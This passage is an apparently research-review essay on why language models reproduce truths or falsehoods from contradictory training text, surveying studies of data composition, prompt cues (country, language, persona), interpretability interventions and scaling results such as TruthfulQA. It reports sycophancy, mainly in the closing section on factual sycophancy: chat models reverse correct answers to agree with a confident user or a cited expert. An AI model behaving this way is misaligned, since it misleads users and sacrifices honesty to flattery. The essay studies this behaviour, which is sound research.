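The models did not favor the truth over the coherent false rules in the main corpora at any size. The shares in the table are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one's share was 46.7% to 49.3%. In the models with 418 million parameters or more, its share was 49.3% to 50.7%.

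Krestnikov found the same thing in ordinary prose. He copied 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced every name consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of the original and altered text ranked the original paragraph higher in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

In one exception, a separate experiment used a false rule that added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem. The correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, even though the error followed a single rule and the solutions had matching lengths. Krestnikov offers no tested explanation but notes that the rule left the rest of each derivation correct. Perhaps a rule that changes only the first multiplication is harder to learn than one that applies throughout, but this is a guess.

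He also tested errors that varied between problems but followed a rule. Each wrong answer was the right answer plus one of ten amounts listed in a table, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which amount to add. If the table's entry for 7 was 4, for example, the wrong answer to any problem whose chosen number ended in 7 was too large by 4. A model can learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The share was close to 50% when the amount depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, and between 53% and 56% when the models couldn't learn how the amount was chosen at all.

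At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1% against only the wrong answer that the pattern selected, so a share below 50% doesn't mean that the false system won. Very roughly, the correct answer had 43% of the probability, the selected wrong answer 24%, and all the other wrong answers the remaining third. The models may have moved towards the false system or just become less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov had deleted the models and couldn't check which. The training problems also differed between conditions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

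### What became of the compression explanation

In the first version of his paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes longer to describe. He has since withdrawn this claim because neither of the two experiments he based it on supports it under the corrected measure.

In the first experiment, each type of problem had several false rules, selected at random in the corpus. Going from one false rule to two left the correct answer's share of the probability almost unchanged (47.9% to 47.8%), even though pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, which looked like good evidence for compression. The second experiment used a single false rule with an increasingly long table of constants. When the table grew from one constant to 64, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% measured against only the error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6%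 to 51.3% measured against all possible errors. In both experiments, the models had failed to learn which error would appear and had spread their probability over several.

He withdrew two other claims. One was that coherent errors beat the truth, an apparent effect that came from their shorter length. The other was that the preference for truth over random errors is present at every model size. He now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments and one interpretation of the remaining results, not as something he has measured.

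He also describes limits to the surviving results. All except the Wikipedia test come from formal mathematics, because the corrected measure requires a complete list of possible errors. His largest models are far smaller than commercial ones and were trained on less than half of their training collection. A model with an older design and 413 million parameters had a share of only 51.2% against random errors, so the effect may depend partly on the type of network.

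A bigger limitation for the optimistic view is that most of his false rules conflicted only with the correct solutions to the same problems. Real falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, often conflict with facts on other subjects. In a side experiment closer to this situation, he took coherent errors and added steps that checked answers across different types of problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51% to 61% at 86 million. He didn't compute the corrected share for these models, so the increase may not reflect a real preference. The most plausible reason for optimism, that facts support each other across subjects, is therefore still largely untested.

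### Style as a sign of agreement

In Krestnikov's corpora, right and wrong solutions looked alike. On the web, right and wrong claims often differ in style, and style might affect which of two claims a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this by inventing 1,000 people and writing two contradictory sets of biographies for each. The sets gave different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers, and they differed in style. For example, one might read like newspaper articles and the other like a novel. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on five biographies from each set per person. Then they counted how often the model gave a short statement of a fact from the first set a higher probability than the conflicting statement from the second.

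| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The model favored the newspaper version about as often (64.8%) when the test statements were in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Three other models, two of them trained on Chinese text, showed preferences in the same direction, but the strength varied a lot, with scores for newspapers against social media ranging from 57.2% to 77.3%.

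Krestnikov's objection to pair accuracy is weak here because each side had one definite answer. But the scores hide large differences between types of fact. The newspaper version won 80% of the time for birth dates and only 55% for employers. The model also learned newspaper biographies faster when there was no conflict, so part of the preference may reflect how easy a fact is to pick out of the text. "Born on May 29, 2012" is easier to find than a date in the middle of a fairy-tale opening.

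Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour text with features that, elsewhere in the corpus, tend to accompany claims that other texts support. They tested this with invented newspapers, so the model could not already have learned to favour one. For each person in one group, the training text included a biography from source A, a contradictory one from source B, and ten biographies without a source. In some runs, nine of those ten agreed with A, and in others they split evenly. For each person in a second group, the text included only the two contradictory biographies, so no other biography supported either version.

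The researchers then tested the model on the second group. When the ten biographies in the first group had split evenly, the model preferred neither source. The more of them agreed with A, the more often it chose A's version for the second group as well. This happened even when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. The model had learned from the first group which source the majority supported, and applied this to the second.

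The same procedure removed the preference for newspapers when newspapers and novels had equal support in the training text, and reversed it when nine out of ten biographies agreed with the novels. Together with the experiment in which Krasheninnikov and colleagues marked reliable statements with a random string, this is good evidence that models can learn which sources to favour, though they learn which sources agree with other text rather than which are true. Li and colleagues used only artificial biographies and changed the preferences by fine-tuning, so they haven't shown that the original preference for newspapers arose this way during pretraining.

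The closest later studies test related claims but don't repeat the comparison of styles. Pham and colleagues adopted the conflicting-biographies method to find where in a network the conflict arises. GPT-2 XL's certainty about its answer rose steadily through the middle layers whether or not it was trained on contradictory biographies. In the model trained on them, certainty fell only in about the last eight of its 48 layers. Pham and colleagues found no evidence of a general component for resolving such conflicts, and suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts.

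In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) put conflicting claims in the prompt instead of the training text. The 13 models they tested, all with publicly available weights, preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. This fits the explanation based on agreement, although a model may treat its prompt differently from its training text.

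### When one answer is more common

Most real disputes don't have equal numbers of true and false statements, so Krestnikov also trained his smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters, on corpora in which solutions following a coherent false rule outnumbered correct ones. When 60% of the solutions were false, the models ranked the false answer higher in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, they did so in 90%. Each problem had only one possible wrong answer, so these figures avoid the usual flaw of pair accuracy. They measure how often the false answer ranked higher, not how much probability the models gave it. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the false answer a probability of 60% in the first case, and would therefore rank it higher in every pair.

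*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also found that frequency affects which answer a model favours. Its experiment trained several existing models further, varying how often the text linked people to particular institutions while keeping the people, the number of sentences about each and the test prompts the same. With equal exposure, the models had almost no preference between the competing answers. As exposure became less equal, the preference grew, about ten times as steeply in Ministral as in Llama.

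Models can favor the correct answer even when random errors outnumber it. When Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and four different random errors, models with 86 million parameters still assigned the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency matching predicts. The correct solution ranked above a wrong one in 76% of comparisons, partly because the wrong solutions split the remaining probability.

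This division of probability makes pair accuracy a poor measure of preference, but it can help a model answer correctly when the most likely next token is always chosen. When the training text contained equal amounts of truth and error, models of this size solved 52.8% of new problems if the errors were random and 35.5% if they were coherent. A popular myth is more like a coherent error, because people tend to repeat it in much the same form.

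## How much the prompt decides the answer

Krestnikov measured his models on prompts that favoured neither answer, but few real prompts are like that. People write in a particular language, often mention where they live, and frequently ask in the middle of a longer conversation, and any of these can act as a cue. Brette says that the prompt determines whether a model gives a statement or its contrary. Researchers can check this by keeping the question the same, changing one cue at a time and counting how often the answer changes.

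A model that samples its answers will sometimes change them even when the prompt stays the same, so a count of how often answers change between prompts needs a baseline. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that models gave different answers in Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, and that the format of the question also affected the answers. But it also found a lot of variation between identical runs, even in top-tier models. Researchers who ask each version of a question only once can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt.

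### Place

Some questions have different correct answers in different countries. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, so a model should use any cue about the country in the prompt rather than always answer "September". In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) built a set of 1,700 English multiple-choice questions of this type, each paired with two countries that have different correct answers. In one question, the term news coverage would use for a kindergarten programme for four- and five-year-olds is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States.

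The model receives each question twice, once with each country named in the prompt. An answer's score is its log probability averaged over its tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If A is the right answer for the first country and B for the second, then

margin(country) = score(A | country) − score(B | country)

The model switches on a pair if the margin is positive when the prompt names the first country and negative when it names the second. A model that prefers A both times has not switched, even though its correct answer for one country would count toward ordinary accuracy.

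If neither prompt names a country, the two prompts are identical, so the margin is the same for both and can't change sign. The switching rate without a country is therefore zero by construction, regardless of what the model has learned.

The researchers trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. Some models received each article with its web address, country and continent at the top, while others received the same articles without these labels. The percentages of pairs on which the models switched were:

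| Condition | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No country in the prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Country in the prompt, no labels in training | 6.0 | 21.4 |
| Country in the prompt, labels in training | 7.8 | 24.1 |

Naming the country had an effect, but even in the best case about three pairs in four did not switch. Under a stricter count, which also requires the right answer to beat the other two options both times, the models with labels succeeded on about 2% of pairs at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 3 billion.

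Some of these failures probably happen because the model never learned the right answer, such as which department publishes Sri Lanka's census. Mukherjee and colleagues think that models have often memorised the competing facts and fail to select the right one, but the switching rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. The wording of a question can also conflict with the country named in the prompt. The kindergarten question mentions "a province", which suggests Canada even when the prompt names the United States.

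The rise from 6% to 21% is hard to attribute to size alone, because the larger and smaller models received different prompts. The larger models were instructed to answer for the named country and not a different one, while the smaller models were only told which country the question was about.

Existing models with up to about 4 billion parameters did no better, switching on between 2% and 25% of pairs when the prompt included the country. Three Qwen3.5 base models scored 8.5%, 22.4% and 3.6%, in order of size. Post-training sometimes made a large difference. One of Google's Gemma 4 models went from 2.3% as a base model to 23.2% in its chat version. The chat version may have been better at following the instruction to use the country, although in other families post-training made little difference or reduced switching.

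### What labels in the training text do

Labels in training raised the switching rate by only 1.7 points at the smaller size and 2.8 at the larger, but they matter more in other tests. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average across ten tasks as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

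The labels also made web addresses effective cues. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the model with labels answered 54.7% correctly when the prompt had no address. It answered 60.9% correctly when the address of the trivia site Fact Monster came before the question, and 53.6% when the address of the imageboard 4chan did. An address contains no information about the question, so the 7-point difference has to come from what the model learned about text from each site. Addresses that Gao and colleagues made up to suit each task raised the same model's ten-task average from 56.7% to 57.2%. The ordinary model's average rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

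A missing cue can hurt a model's performance more than a misleading one. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% when the prompt had no address, presumably because it had come to rely on them.

Random strings worked just as well as real domain names, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on what the names mean, for example on a model learning that Wikipedia is usually reliable. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, as we would expect if models learn who says what. But short topic labels such as "technology leader biography" gave almost the same improvement, so the experiment supports grouping in general more than it supports grouping by author.

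Labels also can't supply facts that the text lacks. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent out of the training data, the models became worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels.

### Language

Writers in different languages often disagree, so the language of a question is a cue to which sources are relevant. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined state media in the web collections that developers use for training and found that Russian and Ukrainian outlets take opposing positions on Crimea. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in these collections and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. If a model weights its sources by how well they fit the context, asking the same question in another language should change how much each source influences the answer.

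In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement was that Russia's historical ties give it a legitimate claim to Crimea, and the pro-Ukrainian statement was that Ukraine's recognised borders give Ukraine one. The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

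| Language of the question | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The average answer favored Ukraine in every language, including Russian. Changing the language shifted the average by as much as 43 points but never reversed it, although an average over 20 statements could hide reversals on individual ones. Answers favored Ukraine more in the languages of countries that gave it more aid relative to their wealth, with a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors.

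Chupilkin suggests that competing narratives enter the training text and reappear in the answers, but did not trace any narrative through the data. The result for Sango, the language at the end of the range, suggests that poor understanding is another possible cause. A model that understands a language poorly may give everything middling ratings, which would also move the balance towards zero. This can't easily explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since current models handle both well.

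Questions about history show a similar pattern. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. They used 12 languages and collected about 76,000 answers. For each claimant they compared how often the models mentioned that person in the claimant's own language and in the others:

| Claimant | Own language | Mentioned in own language (%) | Mentioned in other languages (%) |
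|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Reis (telephone) | German | 65 | 51 |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Wright (aeroplane) | English | 99 | 98 |
| Newton (calculus) | English | 100 | 100 |

Asking in the claimant's own language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80, after adjustment for the length of the answer, the form of the question and other factors. If the models would otherwise mention someone half the time, this raises the rate to 64%. The rate could barely rise for people like Newton, whom the models mention in nearly every answer anyway.

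These differing answers are mostly compatible. Only 4.6% gave one name as settled fact. Another 34.9% named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and 60.5% treated the question as open. An answer that discusses Marconi and Popov is compatible with one that discusses Marconi and Tesla, though they would leave a reader with different impressions. The models therefore usually attributed contradictory claims, as a good encyclopedia does. They did so less reliably for some inventions than for others. For insulin, 23.6% of answers gave a single name, compared with 0.8% for radio.

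The form of the question also mattered. When the question was only who invented something, 11.2% of answers gave one name as settled, compared with 3.1% when it included two candidates. A user who already knows about a dispute is therefore more likely to be told about it.

Guey and colleagues could not establish why the language has this effect. The answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the others, so the models were not just listing more names. The size of the claimant's Wikipedia article in each language did not explain the difference either. Because the models almost always replied in the language of the question, the study can't separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's. Asking in Russian for a reply in English would help to do so.

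### Changing the training text

None of these comparisons changes the training text, which is necessary to show that it causes the difference. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed it for Llama 2, an older model with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese in its training data. They continued its training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then asked the model about China's leaders and institutions.

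All three sets made the answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and referred to the country's "people's democracy". The second set of documents serves as a control because it covers the same events, so the larger effect of the scripted news must come from how its articles describe those events.

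The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, so text in one language can change a model's answers in another.

Commercial models behave as this experiment would predict. In a study by Waight and colleagues, nine people compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The study also found that, across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models tended to describe a government more favourably in its country's language if the press there was less free. Text that is not propaganda could also contribute, since people may write more warmly about their own country.

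### When the language makes little difference

Other studies found weaker effects or none. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), switching from English to French, Russian or Chinese seldom changed the positions four models took on disputes between countries. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covered four East Asian disputes, including the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. Answers often favoured Korea when the question was in Korean, but rarely favoured Japan when it was in Japanese.

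The developer can matter more than the language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on the political status of Taiwan. Several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 on the benchmark in both languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' ratings of political figures varied with both the developer's region and the language of the prompt. The researchers note that the two are hard to separate, because a developer's region also affects which languages go into the training data.

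The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. A rating of agreement or a list of names can show a small shift, but a forced choice between two countries changes only if the shift crosses the midpoint. On the current evidence, the language of the prompt often changes the emphasis and strength of an answer, and less often reverses it.

### Who is speaking and who is asking

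A prompt can also state an identity directly. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation*, models mostly gave neutral replies to open questions about the disputes. They took sides more often when the question included a persona, but also when it asked them to make a choice or answer "true" or "false". Some of the apparent effect of identity may therefore come from asking for a definite answer.

The persona examples in Bigelow and colleagues' prompts gave the model a character to play. A user who mentions an opinion gives the model a different kind of cue, because it is writing a reply to the user rather than the user's next message.

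Someone replying to a flat-Earth claim will probably agree with it on a flat-Earth forum but may well correct it in the comments under a science article. The mixture of sources in the training text therefore doesn't by itself predict which way a user's opinion will push the answer. Chat models sometimes abandon a correct answer to agree with the user, a behaviour that the general truth probes of Ying and colleagues mostly failed to detect. If a model does this in settings where human writers would usually object, identifying the source can't explain it, and post-training is a more likely cause.

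### Earlier errors in the conversation

A model's earlier answers become part of the context, so a mistake can cue further mistakes. But wrong answers at the start of the prompt had little effect on most of the models that Burns and colleagues tested.

The effect was much larger in a preregistered experiment on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's chat model of early 2023. The questions were easy choices between two words, such as whether apples are red or blue. The experimenter inserted between 0 and 10 wrong answers into the conversation as though the model had given them, then asked a new question. A bug badly distorted the first version of the results, so the figures here come from the corrected version.

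With most of the ten opening instructions tested, one or two wrong answers had little effect on later replies. After that, the share of wrong replies rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional error, reaching roughly 70% after ten. When the instruction told the model to be consistent with its previous answers, more than 90% of replies were wrong after only four errors. Describing the model as an AI with an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 did not significantly change how quickly the errors built up.

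The gradual rise is evidence against the simulator view's prediction that a single wrong answer should reveal an unreliable speaker, since a reliable one almost never says that apples are blue. Suppose 1% of the speakers who fit the start of the conversation always answer wrongly, and the others are wrong 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer raises the probability that the speaker is unreliable from 1% to about 50%, and a second raises it to 99%. After two errors, GPT-3.5 still answered wrongly less than 10% of the time, far less often than this calculation implies.

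One could make each error weaker evidence. If every error multiplied the odds of a wrong reply by 1.72, the share of wrong replies would climb from 1% to 70% over ten errors:

| Errors in the conversation | Wrong replies if every error counts equally |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 10 | 70% |

The experiment's nearly straight line implies a figure closer to 30% after five errors, so the earlier errors seem to have counted for more than the later ones, measured in odds. The comparison is rough because the 1% starting point is an assumption. Bigelow and colleagues also found that earlier examples counted for more than later ones when the examples were of a persona.

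GPT-3.5 also probably wasn't becoming less accurate in any ordinary sense. Ten absurd answers in a row look like a game where the rule is to pick the wrong word, and a model that detects this pattern will continue it. A conversation with a few plausible mistakes might have a different effect. The experimenter also wrote all the earlier errors, so the study doesn't show how often a model would make more mistakes after making one by itself.

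*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 models consistently asserted a single answer even when their prompts contained contradictory information.

### Where in the network the answer is settled

If a cue can change the answer, both answers must be available somewhere in the model. Pham and colleagues looked for the layer where one answer becomes more likely than the other in their models trained on contradictory biographies. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

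The conflict made the other three models less certain only in their final layers, as it had in GPT-2 XL. The logit lens does not always show accurately what a network is computing, especially in early layers, so the researchers also intervened directly on the models.

They tried to make the model give the first of the two conflicting answers for people about whom it had given the second. In one method, they replaced the output of a single attention layer with the output of the same layer in a version of the model that had learned only the first answer, because it was trained on one biography per person. Attention layers move information from earlier words to the current position, and each consists of many parallel units called heads. In another method, they selected the 30 heads across the network that contributed most to the first answer. They ran the model twice and multiplied the output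 of these heads by five on the second run.

The researchers then repeated both interventions on real people and events, using statements from an existing dataset and altered versions that contradicted them. The percentages of answers that changed as intended were:

| Model | One layer replaced, invented people | One layer replaced, real subjects | 30 heads amplified, invented people | 30 heads amplified, real subjects |
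|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21 | 14 | 96 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62 | 43 | 92 | 57 |
| OPT-2.7B | 67 | 30 | 99 | 68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59 | 27 | 84 | 48 |

Replacing one layer changed most answers about invented people in three of the models, but only a minority of answers in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, the most of the four models, and seems to spread the decision over more of them. Amplifying well-chosen heads changed nearly all the answers about invented people, so a model that had given one answer could usually still be made to give the other.

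Both interventions worked less well on real subjects. Pham and colleagues think this is because real names already occur in the original training data in ways that nobody controlled, so fewer heads support only one of the two answers. In OPT-2.7B, about 14 of the selected heads did so for an invented person, but only 7 for a real subject. Contradictions that a model picks up naturally during pretraining may be even harder to separate.

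These interventions are not a way to make a model truthful, because the researchers chose the heads separately for each case and had to know which answer they wanted. When they used the same heads for every case, they changed between 5% and 52% of the answers about invented people and between 3% and 29% of those about real subjects. They suggest that the final answer depends on which fact's circuit the prompt activates more strongly. That would explain how a small change of wording can reverse an answer without the model losing either fact. However, they tested this explanation by altering activations, and nobody has yet traced how a cue in the prompt, such as a country or a language, affects the heads that determine the answer.

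## What more parameters and more data change

Pham and colleagues traced the conflict in four models, each with at most about 4 billion parameters, and commercial models are much larger. Brette claims that scaling alone cannot remove the contradictions. But developers usually change several things at once when they build a bigger model, and the arithmetic of log loss implies a different result for each change.

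More parameters let a model get closer to the lowest possible loss on a given corpus. Small models assign some probability to answers that nobody wrote. As a model grows, that probability should shift to the true answer and the common false one, until each matches its share of the text. A larger model should also detect weaker cues about who is writing. Neither effect changes which probabilities minimize the loss on a neutral prompt.

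Adding more text in the same proportions doesn't change the share that supports each answer, but it makes those shares easier to estimate. Suppose 70% of writers give the right answer to an obscure question. If the corpus includes only five documents about it, there is a 16% chance that most of them are wrong. With 51 documents, the chance is well under 1%. Extra text therefore helps with rare questions that most writers answer correctly, but with a popular misconception it only makes it more certain that most documents in the corpus are wrong.

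Changing the mix of training text changes the probabilities the model learns to match. If developers add documents that assert the truth, those documents make up a larger share of the text, and the model should assign the truth a higher probability. More context with each question, such as a longer prompt, can lower the minimum loss because it may reveal what kind of source is writing. The answer then depends more on the context, which helps the user only if the context points to a good source.

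### Larger models that repeated more misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a model might say something false. One is that the model has failed to learn something from its training text, such as multiplication, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and answered 14,812. A better fit to the text should reduce such errors. The other is that the false answer is common in the text. Lin and colleagues called these answers imitative falsehoods and expected a better fit to make them more frequent.

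The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. They tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and discarded any that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. Each model gave free-form answers, always choosing the most likely next token, and the researchers judged the answers. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" qualified.

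The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the 175-billion-parameter model predicted seven years of bad luck. Even with the prompt about Professor Smith, the 175-billion-parameter model answered only 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

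The mirror example suggests that small models may have scored well by being vague, and the larger models did give more informative answers. But larger models also tended to score lower when choosing between prewritten answers, where vagueness can't help. On that test, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model scored 12% lower than the 125-million-parameter one, and no model clearly beat random guessing.

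Selecting questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong could also have made that model look worse than smaller ones. This can't explain why larger GPT-Neo/J models did worse, because the researchers didn't use those models to select questions. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Misconceptions therefore probably caused the larger models' worse results on the original questions.

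Minimizing log loss trains a model to match how often each answer follows a question in its training text. Where the false answer is more common than the true one, a program that always takes the model's most likely token should repeat the misconception every time once the model has learned those frequencies. Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would dramatically improve its score, and expected more from combining scale with better prompts or further training.

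### Trends that reversed

TruthfulQA was an early case of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find other cases, reported in *Inverse Scaling*. They tested the 99 submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training computation varied by a factor of about 100,000. Eleven tasks won $5,000 prizes, but no submission met the criteria for the larger prizes. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers on at least 98% of the examples checked.

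The prize-winning tasks most relevant to contradictory text used prompts that conflicted with what the model had memorised. In one, the model had to repeat sentences exactly, including one with the misspelling "prios". Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones more often changed it to "priors". In another, the model had to treat π as 462 and then answer a question about it. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models rely more on their training text and less on the prompt in such cases. If so, the prompt sometimes affects the answer less as models grow, the opposite of what Brette's argument would suggest.

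Some of these trends reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved steadily on one and kept falling on four. Adding one solved example to the prompt made performance on the last four level off or turn upwards.

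Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier, misleading one. In their explanation, which they didn't test, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the misleading one, and large models learn to ignore it. Even after a reversal, the largest model could still do badly, and on the task of copying misspelled sentences it was no better than the smallest. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, the trend reversed in the other direction, with performance first improving with size and then getting worse.

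*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an early 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reported that the most capable models now often got the highest scores. Scores also seemed to rise with the size of recent base models, so post-training can't be the only cause. But base models still scored substantially lower than chat models that did equally well on general tests, which suggests that post-training also raises scores considerably. The creators were unsure whether the trend in base models would hold for free-form answers.

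Matching fixed frequencies more closely would not reverse the trend. A larger base model might recognise that a plain question about broken mirrors usually appears in articles that debunk the superstition. It would then be following a better cue, and a horoscope-style prompt could still lead it to predict bad luck. Newer base models are also trained on different text, which may include TruthfulQA, since the questions have been public since 2021. The improvement therefore doesn't show that size alone made the models favour the truth.

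### Where newer models stand on misconceptions

Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which suggests that they had not gained much from such tricks on the original. But *Judging by the cover* found that six surface features, including an answer's length and whether it opens with a negation, still help separate true from false answers in the new version.

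Answers that models write themselves are better evidence. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on 511 TruthfulQA questions. They also used SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. These are the percentages of correct answers for ten of the models:

| Model | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 20.4 | 0.0 |
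| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 16.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 35.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 62.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 65.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 38.3 |

Larger Qwen3 models give far more correct answers on TruthfulQA than smaller ones, apart from a small drop between the two smallest that could be chance. The largest model beat GPT-3.5 by 13 points on TruthfulQA but answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly, so knowing more facts can't be the only reason for the improvement. Better post-training and a better choice of training text are plausible reasons.

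These scores are not directly comparable with the 58% from 2021, because Faghih and colleagues didn't count a refusal as correct. A fairer comparison is with the share of answers in 2021 that were both true and informative, which was 21% for the best model and 87% for the human participant. By that rough standard, GPT-4.1 had closed most of the gap with the human participant by 2025, though it still failed to answer nearly a quarter of the questions correctly. The leading models of late 2026 probably do better.

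### Separating size from post-training

A comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 can't show what size contributes, because the training text and post-training also changed. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) separated the effects of size and post-training more carefully in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of a base model and an instruction-tuned version of the same size, where instruction tuning means all of the developer's post-training.

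Each question offered a true answer and a plausible false one. The researchers measured how strongly a model favoured the truth by

margin = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

They computed this margin first with a neutral prompt and then with one that endorsed the false answer. A model switches to the false answer when the endorsement lowers the margin by more than its starting value. It can therefore resist if its margin starts large or falls less.

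Stronger cues reversed more correct answers. Across all the models, an expert's endorsement of the false answer reversed 55% of answers that had been correct, and a random person's endorsement reversed 46%. When the endorsement came from the user, the share rose from 17% if the user was very unsure to 47% if the user was very sure. Saying that the user was a child or a professor, without endorsing an answer, reversed fewer than 1%.

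The researchers then compared the smallest and largest models in each family. The figures are median differences, and a negative number in the second row means that the larger model moved further towards the false answer:

| Difference between smallest and largest model | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Margin under a neutral prompt | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Resistance to the endorsement | −0.85 | +1.44 |
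| Margin after the endorsement | +2.19 | +9.55 |

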